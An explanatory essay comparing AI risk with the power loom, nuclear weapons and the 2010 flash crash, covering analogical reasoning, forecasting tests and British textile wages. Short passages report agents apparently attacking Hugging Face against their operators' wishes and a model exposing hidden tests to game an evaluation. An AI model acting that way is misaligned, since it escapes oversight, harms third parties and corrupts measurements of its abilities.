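# Historical precedents for the risks of artificial intelligence: industrial machinery, nuclear weapons and automated trading

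## Which technologies AI is compared with, and why

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a text, writing a program or planning an experiment. The most capable of these systems are only a few years old, and nobody has a long record of their effects. People who argue about their risks therefore reason from precedents, which are past technologies or episodes whose effects historians can document. Textile machinery, the atomic bomb and computerised share trading all serve as precedents for AI, and they lead to quite different conclusions.

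Economists who compare AI to the power loom are usually concerned with wages. The loom made cloth cheap and helped to make Britain rich, but it ruined the hand weavers, whose earnings fell for decades. If AI resembles the loom, a country should expect growth that leaves some workers worse off, and the sensible policies are retraining, insurance against lost wages and some way of sharing the gains. Officials who compare AI to the atomic bomb are concerned with which rival state gets the technology first, which gets it next, and whether anyone can verify a promise not to build it. People use this comparison to argue both for a treaty and for trying to win the race. Financial regulators may prefer the example of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and US share prices plunged, without anyone having planned it, then mostly recovered within about half an hour. On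 this comparison, the risk from AI comes from the speed of automated systems and the way they interact, and the remedy is a mechanism that halts them long enough for people to examine what is happening.

These conclusions can conflict. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, makes a similar set of three comparisons, but with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones instead of the trading crash. He draws on the nuclear comparison to support audits, containment and export controls, and on the industrial one to support skills, infrastructure and open standards. The computing comparison leads him to expect that a few firms will dominate production while use spreads to nearly everyone. He calls the three complementary, but they are hard to combine in practice, because broad access to powerful models disperses both economic power and the means of attack. Makrehchi himself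 notes that fission needs rare materials and complex plants, whereas a model spreads cheaply once its weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) are outside the developer's control.

### General-purpose and transformative technologies

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two ways a technology can be important. *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, gives the standard account of one of them. It defines a general-purpose technology by three criteria: most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further invention in the sectors that use it. Electricity meets all three. Factories, farms and households adopted it; it became cheaper and more reliable for decades; and the firms that bought motors invented new machines and factory layouts around them. The third criterion explains why the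 gains from such a technology tend to come late. They depend on inventions by people in other industries, who have to see a reason to invest.

A transformative technology changes how most people live or how states compete, whether or not it is general-purpose. Nuclear weapons are transformative because they changed what a great power could risk in a conflict with another, but they are not general-purpose. They did improve, and within a decade of 1945 the hydrogen bomb had multiplied the yield of the first weapons several hundredfold. However, only a handful of states own them, their single purpose is to fight or threaten war, and they have not helped fields such as medicine or textiles invent better processes. Reactors and medical isotopes draw on the same physics, but they are different technologies.

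The distinction affects what we can learn from a precedent about timing. Electricity had its effects as firms adopted it one by one, so someone who reasons from it will expect decades of adjustment. A weapon can alter relations between states as soon as two or three of them hold it. AI could fit both descriptions, so its slow adoption in offices is weak evidence of how soon it could matter to armies.

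Makrehchi lists past upheavals from the invention of writing to the internet and concludes that none was a true singularity, meaning a break after which existing laws and institutions stop working, because societies eventually absorbed every shock into new institutions. The list includes the Columbian Exchange, the transfer of crops, animals, people and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. The Aztec and Inca states did not survive that shock, although European states absorbed it, so whether a shock counts as governable depends a good deal on which state one considers. Makrehchi does allow that AI carries a small chance of outcomes outside the historical pattern.

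### Four kinds of risk

People also choose different precedents because they fear different harms, such as accidents or deliberate misuse. An accident is unintended harm from a faulty or carelessly used system. For example, a diagnostic model that learned from one hospital's scans misreads those of another, and a patient goes untreated. Deliberate misuse can happen even when the system works correctly. A criminal who has a model write code to attack a bank benefits if the model is reliable, so testing for errors does little to reduce this risk.

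Structural harm arises through markets or rivalry between states, even when every system works and every actor behaves sensibly from its own point of view. Suppose two states each hand more of their missile warning to software because each fears that the other will decide faster. Both then have less time to catch a false alarm, and neither can safely reverse the change alone. The hand weavers' losses were also structural, since the power loom did what its owners wanted.

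Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, forecasts an extreme version in which systems that have helped improve their successors for long enough could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes her, reports that such fears come mainly from a small circle of nonprofits and that many of their premises remain hotly contested. It also reports that most of the circle expects extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

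A milder case has already occurred. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents acted against their operators' wishes for days, but OpenAI then moved to contain them, so the episode meets only half of the definition. Older technology offers little that resembles even this half, because looms and bombs sometimes broke or went missing but did not work out ways around their owners' restrictions.

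### What AI systems do at the end of 2026

These arguments centre on AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to pursue a task over many steps. A person gives the agent a goal, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, and may repeat this hundreds of times.

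The best-known measure of how much such agents can do is the time horizon. The nonprofit METR describes how it calculates this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of them while it times them. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task took the humans. The fitted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half.

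The figure was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May, it was at least 16 hours. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure values above 16 hours, so the last usable reading from those tasks is a lower bound. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers counted cheating. For example, the model had slipped code into its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests.

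METR revised the measure in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The revision adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities still grow exponentially, but models do worse where the work calls for judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

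A time horizon of 16 hours describes the difficulty of a task by how long a person needs for it, not how long an agent works unattended. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also notes that the human comparison is a newcomer to the project rather than an experienced employee, that the tasks are tidier than most paid work, and that horizons in other fields may differ by orders of magnitude.

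Figures from inside the companies show how much these limits matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The task length at which the agents succeeded half the time on OpenAI's work was therefore a few hours at most. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice and that the gap is widening. METR already concedes much of the first point in its caveats. The claim that the gap is widening is more interesting but less secure, because it rests largely on OpenAI's figures for June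 to October.

However, there is evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. This would be a feedback loop, a process in which an effect strengthens its own cause, which is why some people compare AI with a nuclear chain reaction. Outsiders cannot properly check the finding because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative.

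### The comparisons in circulation

Industrial machinery, nuclear weapons and automated trading are a small sample of the things AI is compared with. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Maas (2023) collected 55 analogies from experts, policymakers and the public. He sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has. The table gives a selection.

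| Comparison | Aspect of AI | What it brings to policymakers' attention |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | What it is | Ideas from neuroscience; a temptation to see human traits |
| Alien | What it is | Inhumanity, incomprehensibility, deception |
| "Stochastic parrot" (a program that strings words together by probability) | How it works | Bias, mimicry, fundamental limits |
| Animal | How people relate to it | Liability for its acts; protection against abuse |
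| Electricity, fire, the internal combustion engine | What people use it for | Wide use, effects on inequality, capital against labour |
| Nuclear weapons | What people use it for | Races between states, proliferation |
| Toxin | Side-effects | Damage to the reliability of online information |
| Agricultural or Industrial Revolution | Side-effects | Change on the scale of world history |

Only a handful of the 55 comparisons in Maas's collection are precedents. There are records of how long factories took to adopt electricity and of the crises and treaties involving nuclear weapons, but none of dealings with aliens. Automated trading is not in the collection, though it is among the few cases in which machines have already made consequential decisions faster than people could follow. The nearest entry is "complex adaptive system", which Maas connects with critical thresholds and unexpected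 accidents.

The choice among comparisons has practical consequences, because laws and institutions tend to follow it. For over a decade the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, and Maas counts that description among the supports for the creation of US Cyber Command. Courts reason by analogy as a matter of routine. A US statute of 1996 shields online services from liability for what their users post. If judges liken a chatbot to a search engine, its maker may enjoy some of that protection. If they treat the chatbot as the author of its answers, the maker may have to pay for its falsehoods, and many such products would earn much less. International proposals work similarly: to ask for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency is to assume that AI has something like uranium for inspectors to count. (RAND, a US research institute,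 has tried to match governance models from several earlier technologies to AI.)

The words used to describe a problem can influence which solutions people favour, but only to a degree. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read crime described as a "beast" favoured policing, while people who read it described as a "virus" gave more weight to remedies like those used in public health. Even so, most of the "virus" group still preferred law and order.

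A comparison is more harmful when it relies on a causal claim that doesn't hold for AI. Some people defend publishing models that others could misuse by pointing to computer security, where disclosing a flaw has traditionally favoured defenders because they can repair the software. If a model is dangerous because it is good at deceiving people, there may be nothing to repair, or the repair may take years.

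An economist who infers from the power loom that AI will hold down wages for a generation is making a forecast. Its reliability depends on whether the causes that pushed down weavers' pay also apply to AI. Maas holds that an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more tenuous or less suited to a purpose. That may be true of a figure of speech, but a forecast based on an analogy can be wrong.

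## How arguments from historical precedent work and how often they predict correctly

The economist who expects AI to hold down wages because the power loom did so is using an argument from analogy. It reasons that because two things share some features, they probably share a further one. Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI resembles the power loom in certain known respects.
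2. The power loom held down the pay of the workers it competed with.
3. Therefore AI will probably hold down the pay of the workers it competes with.

Philosophers call the loom the source and AI the target. The argument supports its conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that some people who argue by analogy claim a probability for their conclusion, while others claim only that it deserves investigation. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does and that several have moons, and concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had inhabitants. An argument of this more modest kind can show that falling wages are worth preparing for without showing that they are likely.

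The strength of an argument from precedent depends on whether the similarities are relevant to the conclusion, not just on how many there are. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless we know it to be irrelevant. Without that proviso, support would simply rise with the number of known similarities and fall with the number of known differences, and we would accept far too many arguments. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logic as "has the same length as", said of lines. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, works in both directions and passes along a chain. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but the shared logic gives us no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so. Likewise, the power loom and AI have both had angry critics, but that similarity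 is no evidence about how AI will affect wages.

### Shared features and causal links

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 that we set out an analogy in two columns, one for each case. Horizontal relations run across the columns and record where the cases are alike or different. Vertical relations run down a column and record how the facts within one case depend on each other. For Hesse these vertical relations had to be causal. The wage argument looks like this in her scheme:

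| Power loom | AI | Horizontal relation |
|---|---|---|
| The machine did work that people had sold | Models translate, draft text and write programs | Similar |
| Machine-made cloth cost less | Output often costs less, but someone may have to check it | Partly similar |
| Many weavers could not easily move to work that paid as well | Varies by occupation, and largely unknown | Unknown |
| Manufacturers had to build each loom and house it in a mill | A developer can copy a model wherever there are computers to run it | Different |
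| Weavers' pay fell for decades | The pay of competing workers may fall for decades | Inferred |

The left-hand column shows the chain of causes. Cheap machine-made cloth lowered the price that hand weavers could charge, and those who could not find other work had to accept the lower price. If they could have changed jobs easily, the loom might have reduced the number of hand weavers without lowering their pay much. The third row therefore matters more to the conclusion than the first, although the resemblance is clearest in the first and we know least about the third. The fourth row is harder to judge. If AI spreads faster than looms did, workers have less time to retrain, but the adjustment might also end sooner.

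Hesse set three requirements for a good analogy: the cases must share observable features, the relations between features within each case must be causal, and nobody must have shown that the target lacks an essential feature of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that these requirements are on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He knew of no causal link between these properties and the attraction of electricity to pointed metal, but he predicted that lightning would be attracted too and asked for an experiment. Mathematicians also use analogies successfully, although mathematics has no causal relations.

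The philosopher Paul Bartha kept Hesse's emphasis on the vertical relations but loosened it. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) restates his two conditions. First, the arguer must explain how the shared features are linked to the feature to be inferred in the source. The link may be a cause, a statistical correlation or a mathematical proof. Second, nothing must prevent the same kind of link from holding in the target. The economist meets the first condition by explaining how the loom lowered pay, but fails the second if AI differs from the loom in a way that stops this explanation from applying.

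Ignorance makes Bartha's second condition easy to meet, which is a problem for anyone who applies it to AI. If nobody has studied how easily translators can change occupation, nobody can point to an obstacle. Mill seems to have rejected Reid's argument about the planets for a related reason, that astronomers knew so little about the other properties on which life might depend. An analogy that has survived a search for obstacles deserves more confidence than one that nobody has examined.

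### Norton's case against a general formula

John Norton goes further and denies that any general formula can separate good analogies from bad ones. Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* lists analogies that seemed reasonable at the time but failed. Astronomers took dark areas on the moon for seas and lines on Mars for canals. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid would, so physicists inferred that it was a substance whose total quantity never changes. Sound and water waves travel through a medium, so they inferred that light did too. Requiring causal links would not have prevented these mistakes, since a wave in water does depend causally on the water. Physicists found the errors by learning more about heat and light.

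According to Norton, a good analogy is justified by a particular fact that covers both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and watched them grow until they joined it. Mountain peaks on Earth catch the sun before the plains do in the same way, so he concluded that the moon had mountains. The inference was supported by the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast shadows on both bodies. The Earth was only a convenient illustration, and Galileo could have used a person's head turning in the light of a lantern.

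Engineers treat an analogy as a factual claim that they can test by measurement. The Reynolds analogy holds that a fluid flowing through a pipe loses heat to the walls by the same process by which it loses momentum to them. Its exact form is *f*/8 = *St*, where *f* measures the friction and *St*, the Stanton number, measures the rate of heat transfer. The formula lets engineers estimate heat transfer from friction, which is much easier to measure. According to Norton, it is a rather poor approximation for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids. Engineers discovered these limits by experiment, without any rule for weighing similarities against differences.

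Bartha agrees that there is no universal formula but objects that Norton's account covers too few cases. The fact that applies to both cases is often what the investigator hopes to discover, so the argument cannot start from it. This is usually true of AI. Nobody yet knows whether the causes that lowered weavers' pay apply to programmers, and the loom is of interest because it suggests what to look for. Bartha's conditions are useful as questions, but answering them requires evidence about programmers.

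### How people choose a precedent

The most influential psychological theory of how people use analogies is Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes how people line up the relations in two situations and match the objects by the role each plays. For example, a language model corresponds to a loom and a translator to a weaver, though neither pair looks alike, because the model undercuts the translator as the loom undercut the weaver. People then expect whatever is connected to those relations in the familiar case, such as the fall in weavers' pay, to occur in the new one too. They prefer to match systems of connected relations, especially causal ones, over isolated facts.

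This preference does not always lead to true conclusions. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is cold today, like Antarctica, but was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so the analogy with present-day Mars has the more complete set of matching relations. But cold hinders life, so the Antarctic microbes should be stronger evidence for life on ancient Mars than on Mars today. An additional match strengthens an analogy only if the matched feature helps cause the outcome.

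People also have to remember a suitable precedent, and surface resemblance strongly affects which one comes to mind. Gentner reports an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which people had to make a persuasive case about a situation analogous to the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of them used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. Experts are better at recalling cases with the same underlying structure, though mainly within their own field.

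In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how precedents shaped the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. He concluded that forecasts drawn from analogies lay behind most decisions early in the war, as Green and Armstrong (2004) note in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. Three precedents were prominent. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and officials inferred that concessions invite further aggression. In Korea, American-led forces had saved the South from a communist invasion in 1950 but had then provoked China into joining the war. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces had defeated the French army.

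Khong gives Korea the most weight because it helps explain both why President Johnson intervened in Vietnam and why he escalated in steps, to avoid bringing in China again. George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned that the United States would repeat the French defeat. Other officials replied that France had been fighting to keep a colony and had lacked firm support at home.

Korea and Vietnam looked much alike, since each was an Asian country with a communist north, a non-communist south and a border with China. The causal link was weaker, because in Korea a regular army had invaded across a known line, whereas much of the fighting in South Vietnam was against guerrillas who lived among the population. Ball's precedent was the better guide, but we cannot judge from one war how well analogies predict in general.

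### Testing forecasts from analogy

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested this on eight real conflicts, including a sit-in by artists at a gallery, a pay demand by professional athletes, a hostile takeover and a dispute between two states over river water. They described each conflict in two pages or less, disguised those that had already ended where they thought it necessary, and discarded answers from anyone who recognised the conflict. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes, and a random guess would be right 28% of the time on average.

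The researchers recruited experts on conflict or forecasting, largely through e-mail lists. Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others described as many similar past conflicts as they could, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which of the listed outcomes was closest to what had happened in it. For this second group, the researchers then derived each forecast from the outcome of the conflict that the expert had rated most similar. They used this fixed rule because experts may have useful knowledge but combine it badly.

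Unaided experts were right in 32% of their 106 forecasts, averaged across the eight conflicts, which is little better than guessing. Experts who used structured analogies were right in 46% of their 97 forecasts. Those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right in 60% of theirs, perhaps partly because people with such experience know more about that kind of dispute, whatever method they use. Collaborating with other people did not improve the forecasts.

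The advantage of 14 percentage points is less secure than it looks. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but most of the gain came from two. Accuracy rose from 50% to 92% in the water dispute and from 18% to 57% in the athletes' pay dispute. The average gain across the other six was only about five points, and in one of these, a nurses' pay dispute, the unaided experts did better, by 73% to 57%. Green and Armstrong report a probability of 0.04 that chance alone would produce so large an advantage, but they used a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double that probability.

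They also did not assign the experts to methods at random. The questionnaire on analogies took more work and drew relatively few replies, so the people who completed it may have been more diligent. Experts who received that questionnaire but could not think of any analogy made 44 of the unaided forecasts. These were slightly more accurate than the other unaided forecasts, so including them did not exaggerate the benefit of using analogies.

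Forecasting a conflict is also easier in some ways than forecasting a technology. A strike ends within months in one of a few familiar ways, and an expert may have seen dozens of them. A new technology can take decades to have its main effects, nobody can list the outcomes in advance, and few past technologies are as far-reaching as the bomb or the electric motor. The experiment suggests that people who must use analogies should search for several and compare them systematically, but it does not give a success rate that we could apply to predictions about AI.

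In a smaller test on a subject closer to technology, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two government schemes in an EU country, one to subsidise laptops for students and one to teach parents about internet safety. The questions, reported in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, included what share of eligible students would buy a laptop and how many weeks it would take for half of them to join.

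Experts who used a simpler version of structured analogies, in which they made the final forecasts themselves, were 8.4% more accurate than unaided experts. On average, they recalled only one analogy per scheme. Accuracy improved by 27% when experts forecast separately, saw a summary of the group's answers and then revised their forecasts. It improved by 54.4% with face-to-face discussion, but this result comes from a single group of five people, who also used analogies. These forecasts concerned the take-up of familiar products over a short period, so they provide little evidence of how AI will affect wages or wars.

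### How the choice of cases affects the answer

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a small team on a new school curriculum in Israel. As Green and Armstrong retell the story, he asked each member how long it would take to prepare their proposal for the education ministry, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the one member with long experience of such projects to think of similar teams. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

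Kahneman's question replaced a story about one project with a reference class, a set of past cases whose average outcome serves as a forecast for a new one. This works well when there are many past cases and people broadly agree on which ones belong. It is harder when the outcome of a past case is not yet clear. American officials who approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, used the British port of Milford Haven as their precedent, although it had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

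Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to warnings about global warming. They asked experts with different views for earlier cases of widespread alarm about serious harm that people could avert only at considerable cost. They kept 26 cases with known outcomes. Each involved a forecast that the environmental effects of human activity would cause a human catastrophe. Scientists, politicians and the media had endorsed each forecast, and people had called for strong action. Green and Armstrong then coded how accurate each forecast had been and whether government policy had done good or harm, and planned to use a fixed rule to derive their own forecast from these codes.

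The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the approach but thought the execution was badly flawed. Gelman (2013), *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, examines two of the 26 cases that he knew something about, cancer from electrical wiring and cancer from radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. His first objection is that these cases are not comparable with global warming. People once thought that power lines raised the rate of leukaemia among a small group of children, and radon may cause several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Both risks have a clear upper limit, whereas the warnings about warming include the flooding of much of Bangladesh. Gelman accepts that small risks can teach us something about large ones if the extrapolation is an explicit part of the model.

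His second objection is to the coding. Green and Armstrong had coded the radon forecast as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon in the home saves lives. Gelman had worked on radon for years and knew of this only as a minority view. One reader of his post noticed that none of the 26 forecasts was coded "accurate". Another complained of obvious bias in the selection and asked why vaccination was missing. If every case in a reference class is a false alarm, the forecast of another false alarm follows automatically from how the cases were chosen and coded.

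Successful prevention can also distort such a list. Suppose scientists issue 100 serious warnings, 40 of them are correct, and governments act in time on 30 of those 40. Disaster then follows only ten warnings. A historian who counts every warning without a disaster as a false alarm will conclude that scientists are right 10% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

Survivorship bias is a similar problem, in which we see only the cases that survived. Most company histories, for example, are about companies that still exist. Nobody could write the history of a disaster that killed everyone, so any record that people consult will show that humanity has survived so far. An unbroken record of survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though this does not make extinction likely.

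People disagree about which reference class AI belongs in, and some group it with office software while others group it with weapons. The claim that past fears of technology were mostly wrong also depends on which fears the list includes. A forecaster can reduce the problem by choosing a class based on mechanism, setting the rules for inclusion before looking at the outcomes, and reporting how the forecast changes with a different class. Forecasters still need judgment, because there may be only two or three past cases with the right mechanism.

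### What a precedent can offer without a close match

A precedent can be useful without predicting anything. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and found three such uses. The precedent supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry over AI, and warnings about policies that failed. It also widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international body. Hatz argues that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear technology overlook these uses, and that the differences can be instructive when they show why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

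This is convincing for concepts and policy options, but less so for warnings. The claim that a plan will fail for AI because a similar plan failed in 1946 is an ordinary argument from analogy. It depends on the cause of the earlier failure being present again, and historians with only one case cannot rerun it with that cause removed. Hatz notes both limits. Her review also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so it shows how scholars who find the nuclear comparison useful apply it, but not how often their advice is sound.

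### Four checks for a precedent

The theories of analogy and the record of forecasts suggest four questions to ask of any precedent for AI:

1. What mechanism produced the outcome in the precedent?
2. Does AI meet the conditions that this mechanism needs?
3. Which differences between the cases would strengthen, weaken or stop the mechanism?
4. What prediction follows that somebody could check?

Some argue that AI agents which buy and sell goods for companies will cause sudden price crashes, as trading programs did on 6 May 2010. In that crash, automated selling pushed prices down, and the lower prices triggered more automated selling before people could step in. AI agents meet the conditions for the same feedback loop if many of them react to one another's prices at high speed and no person approves each deal, so an agent that drafts orders for a manager to sign does not meet them.

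A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but agents that deal with each other across the internet may have no common off switch, which would make a crash harder to stop. On the other hand, an agent buying steel for a factory needs the steel, so it has less reason than a share trader to sell just because the price has dropped. This would weaken the loop in which falling prices lead to more selling. If the crash of 2010 is a good precedent, sudden price swings without any outside cause will be more common in markets where agents deal freely than in similar markets where people approve each deal. If such swings are equally common in both after several years of heavy use, the crash was a poor precedent for these markets.

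## Spinning, weaving and threshing machines in Britain, 1770–1850

The forecast that AI will hold down wages, as the power loom did, depends on why the weavers' pay fell. Part of the explanation is that spinning machines had earlier made the weavers unusually prosperous. British manufacturers mechanised spinning from the 1770s and most cotton weaving between about 1815 and 1845. Meanwhile, farmers bought threshing machines, which took away much of the farm labourers' winter work.

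### Hand spinning

Weavers make cloth from yarn, which is spun by twisting wool, flax or cotton fibres together. For most of the 18th century, women did this at home on spinning wheels. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny allowed one person to spin many threads at once, and Richard Arkwright's water frame spun yarn in mills using water power. Both machines were commercially viable by the 1770s, and mill yarn soon became so cheap that women stopped using their spinning wheels.

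The economic historian Robert Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, describes this as the first large-scale technological unemployment, in which people lose work because of machines rather than a slump. Whole families became poorer. Farm labourers could not buy their families white bread, beef and beer on their own wages, so they ate potatoes and porridge. Followers of Malthus blamed this poverty on the high birth rate, but Allen thinks the underlying cause was that so many wives had lost their earnings.

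Allen also argues that high wages prompted the invention. In his account, spinners became scarce as the wool trade grew, and their wages rose enough to make even a crude machine worth developing. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider dispute this in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019). Using evidence on spinners' output and earnings from the late 16th century to the early 19th, they found that spinning was widespread and badly paid, and that wages had not risen much before the jenny and the water frame appeared. Allen has defended his view, and they still disagree about how much yarn a typical woman spun in a day. If Humphries and Schneider are right, low pay does little to protect an occupation from machines.

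### The rise and fall of the handloom weavers

Cheap yarn still had to be woven, and for decades people could weave it only on handlooms. Most weavers worked in their own cottages for a manufacturer, who supplied the yarn, collected the cloth and paid by the piece. Allen's estimates show that the number of cotton weavers grew and then collapsed.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cotton cloth woven by power |
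|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | None in use | None |
| 1792 | 95,000 | Experimental | Negligible |
| 1806 | 184,000 | Hundreds | Under 1% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 249,627 | 97% |

Weavers earned about 75 pence a week in 1770, 276 pence in 1805 and 75 pence again by 1830, according to an older survey of the cotton trade cited in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). Before the boom, a weaver earned roughly 70% of a building labourer's wage. Allen calculates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned on average 93% more than that ratio would have given them, which is about a third more than the labourer earned.

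Weavers' high pay gave inventors a reason to replace them. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, spent about £30,000 on power looms from the 1780s without producing a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport succeeded in the early 1800s, although his loom passed the shuttle across the cloth only 35 times a minute, averaged over the working day, while a good handloom weaver managed 65. A mill could run for 12 to 14 hours a day, and its owner could hire women for less than male weavers earned at home. A new machine for stiffening the yarn with flour paste also let one weaver mind two looms.

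Allen calculated the cost of a standard piece of cloth woven by hand and by power loom. During the boom, handloom cloth sold for about 300 pence a piece, a price the power loom could match at 33 passes of the shuttle a minute. If weavers had still earned their old, lower wage, the cloth would have sold for about 245 pence, and the power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete. Power looms did not reach that speed until around 1820. On these figures, the boom in hand weaving led to its replacement well over a decade sooner.

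In the 1840s, linen employers in Ulster kept their hand weavers, who cost about a shilling (12 pence) a day, even though the power looms that had already displaced cotton weavers in Britain could weave linen with minor changes. They began to install power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had made labour scarcer and more expensive. This is good evidence that wages affect when employers adopt a machine, but weaker evidence for Allen's further claim that inventors might never have perfected the power loom without the weavers' boom.

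Hand weavers' pay fell long before most of them left the trade. In 1832 there were 227,000 hand weavers, only 5% fewer than in 1820, although their weekly earnings had dropped by almost three-quarters since 1805. The power loom was probably not the only cause at first, because earnings began to fall after the Battle of Waterloo in 1815 and power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth in 1820. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and the boom had drawn in many people, who now competed for the same work. By mid-century, building labourers in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as the remaining hand weavers.

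### Engels' pause

The weavers' experience may not have been typical of British workers. Across the whole workforce, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this period of lagging wages after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists had taken nearly all the gains from growth. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

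We can see what these figures imply by writing the average wage as

*w* = *s* × (*Y*/*L*),

where *Y* is national output, *L* is the number of workers and *s* is labour's share, the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. If output per worker grows by 46% and the wage by 12%, labour's share must change by a factor of 1.12/1.46, or about 0.77. A share of 60% in 1780 would thus have fallen to 46% by 1840. Allen himself estimates a smaller fall, from about 60% in the late 18th century to around a half in the middle of the 19th. One reason is that he calculated the shares with his own cost-of-living index, on which real wages rose by 18% between 1780 and 1840.

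Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. The new methods needed mills and machines, and the growing towns needed houses and roads. Employers could not easily substitute more workers for missing equipment, so owners of capital could earn a high return. The rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to over 20% by the middle of the 19th. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved and invested about a fifth of their profits. Eventually there was enough capital to equip the workforce properly, and wages began to rise with output.

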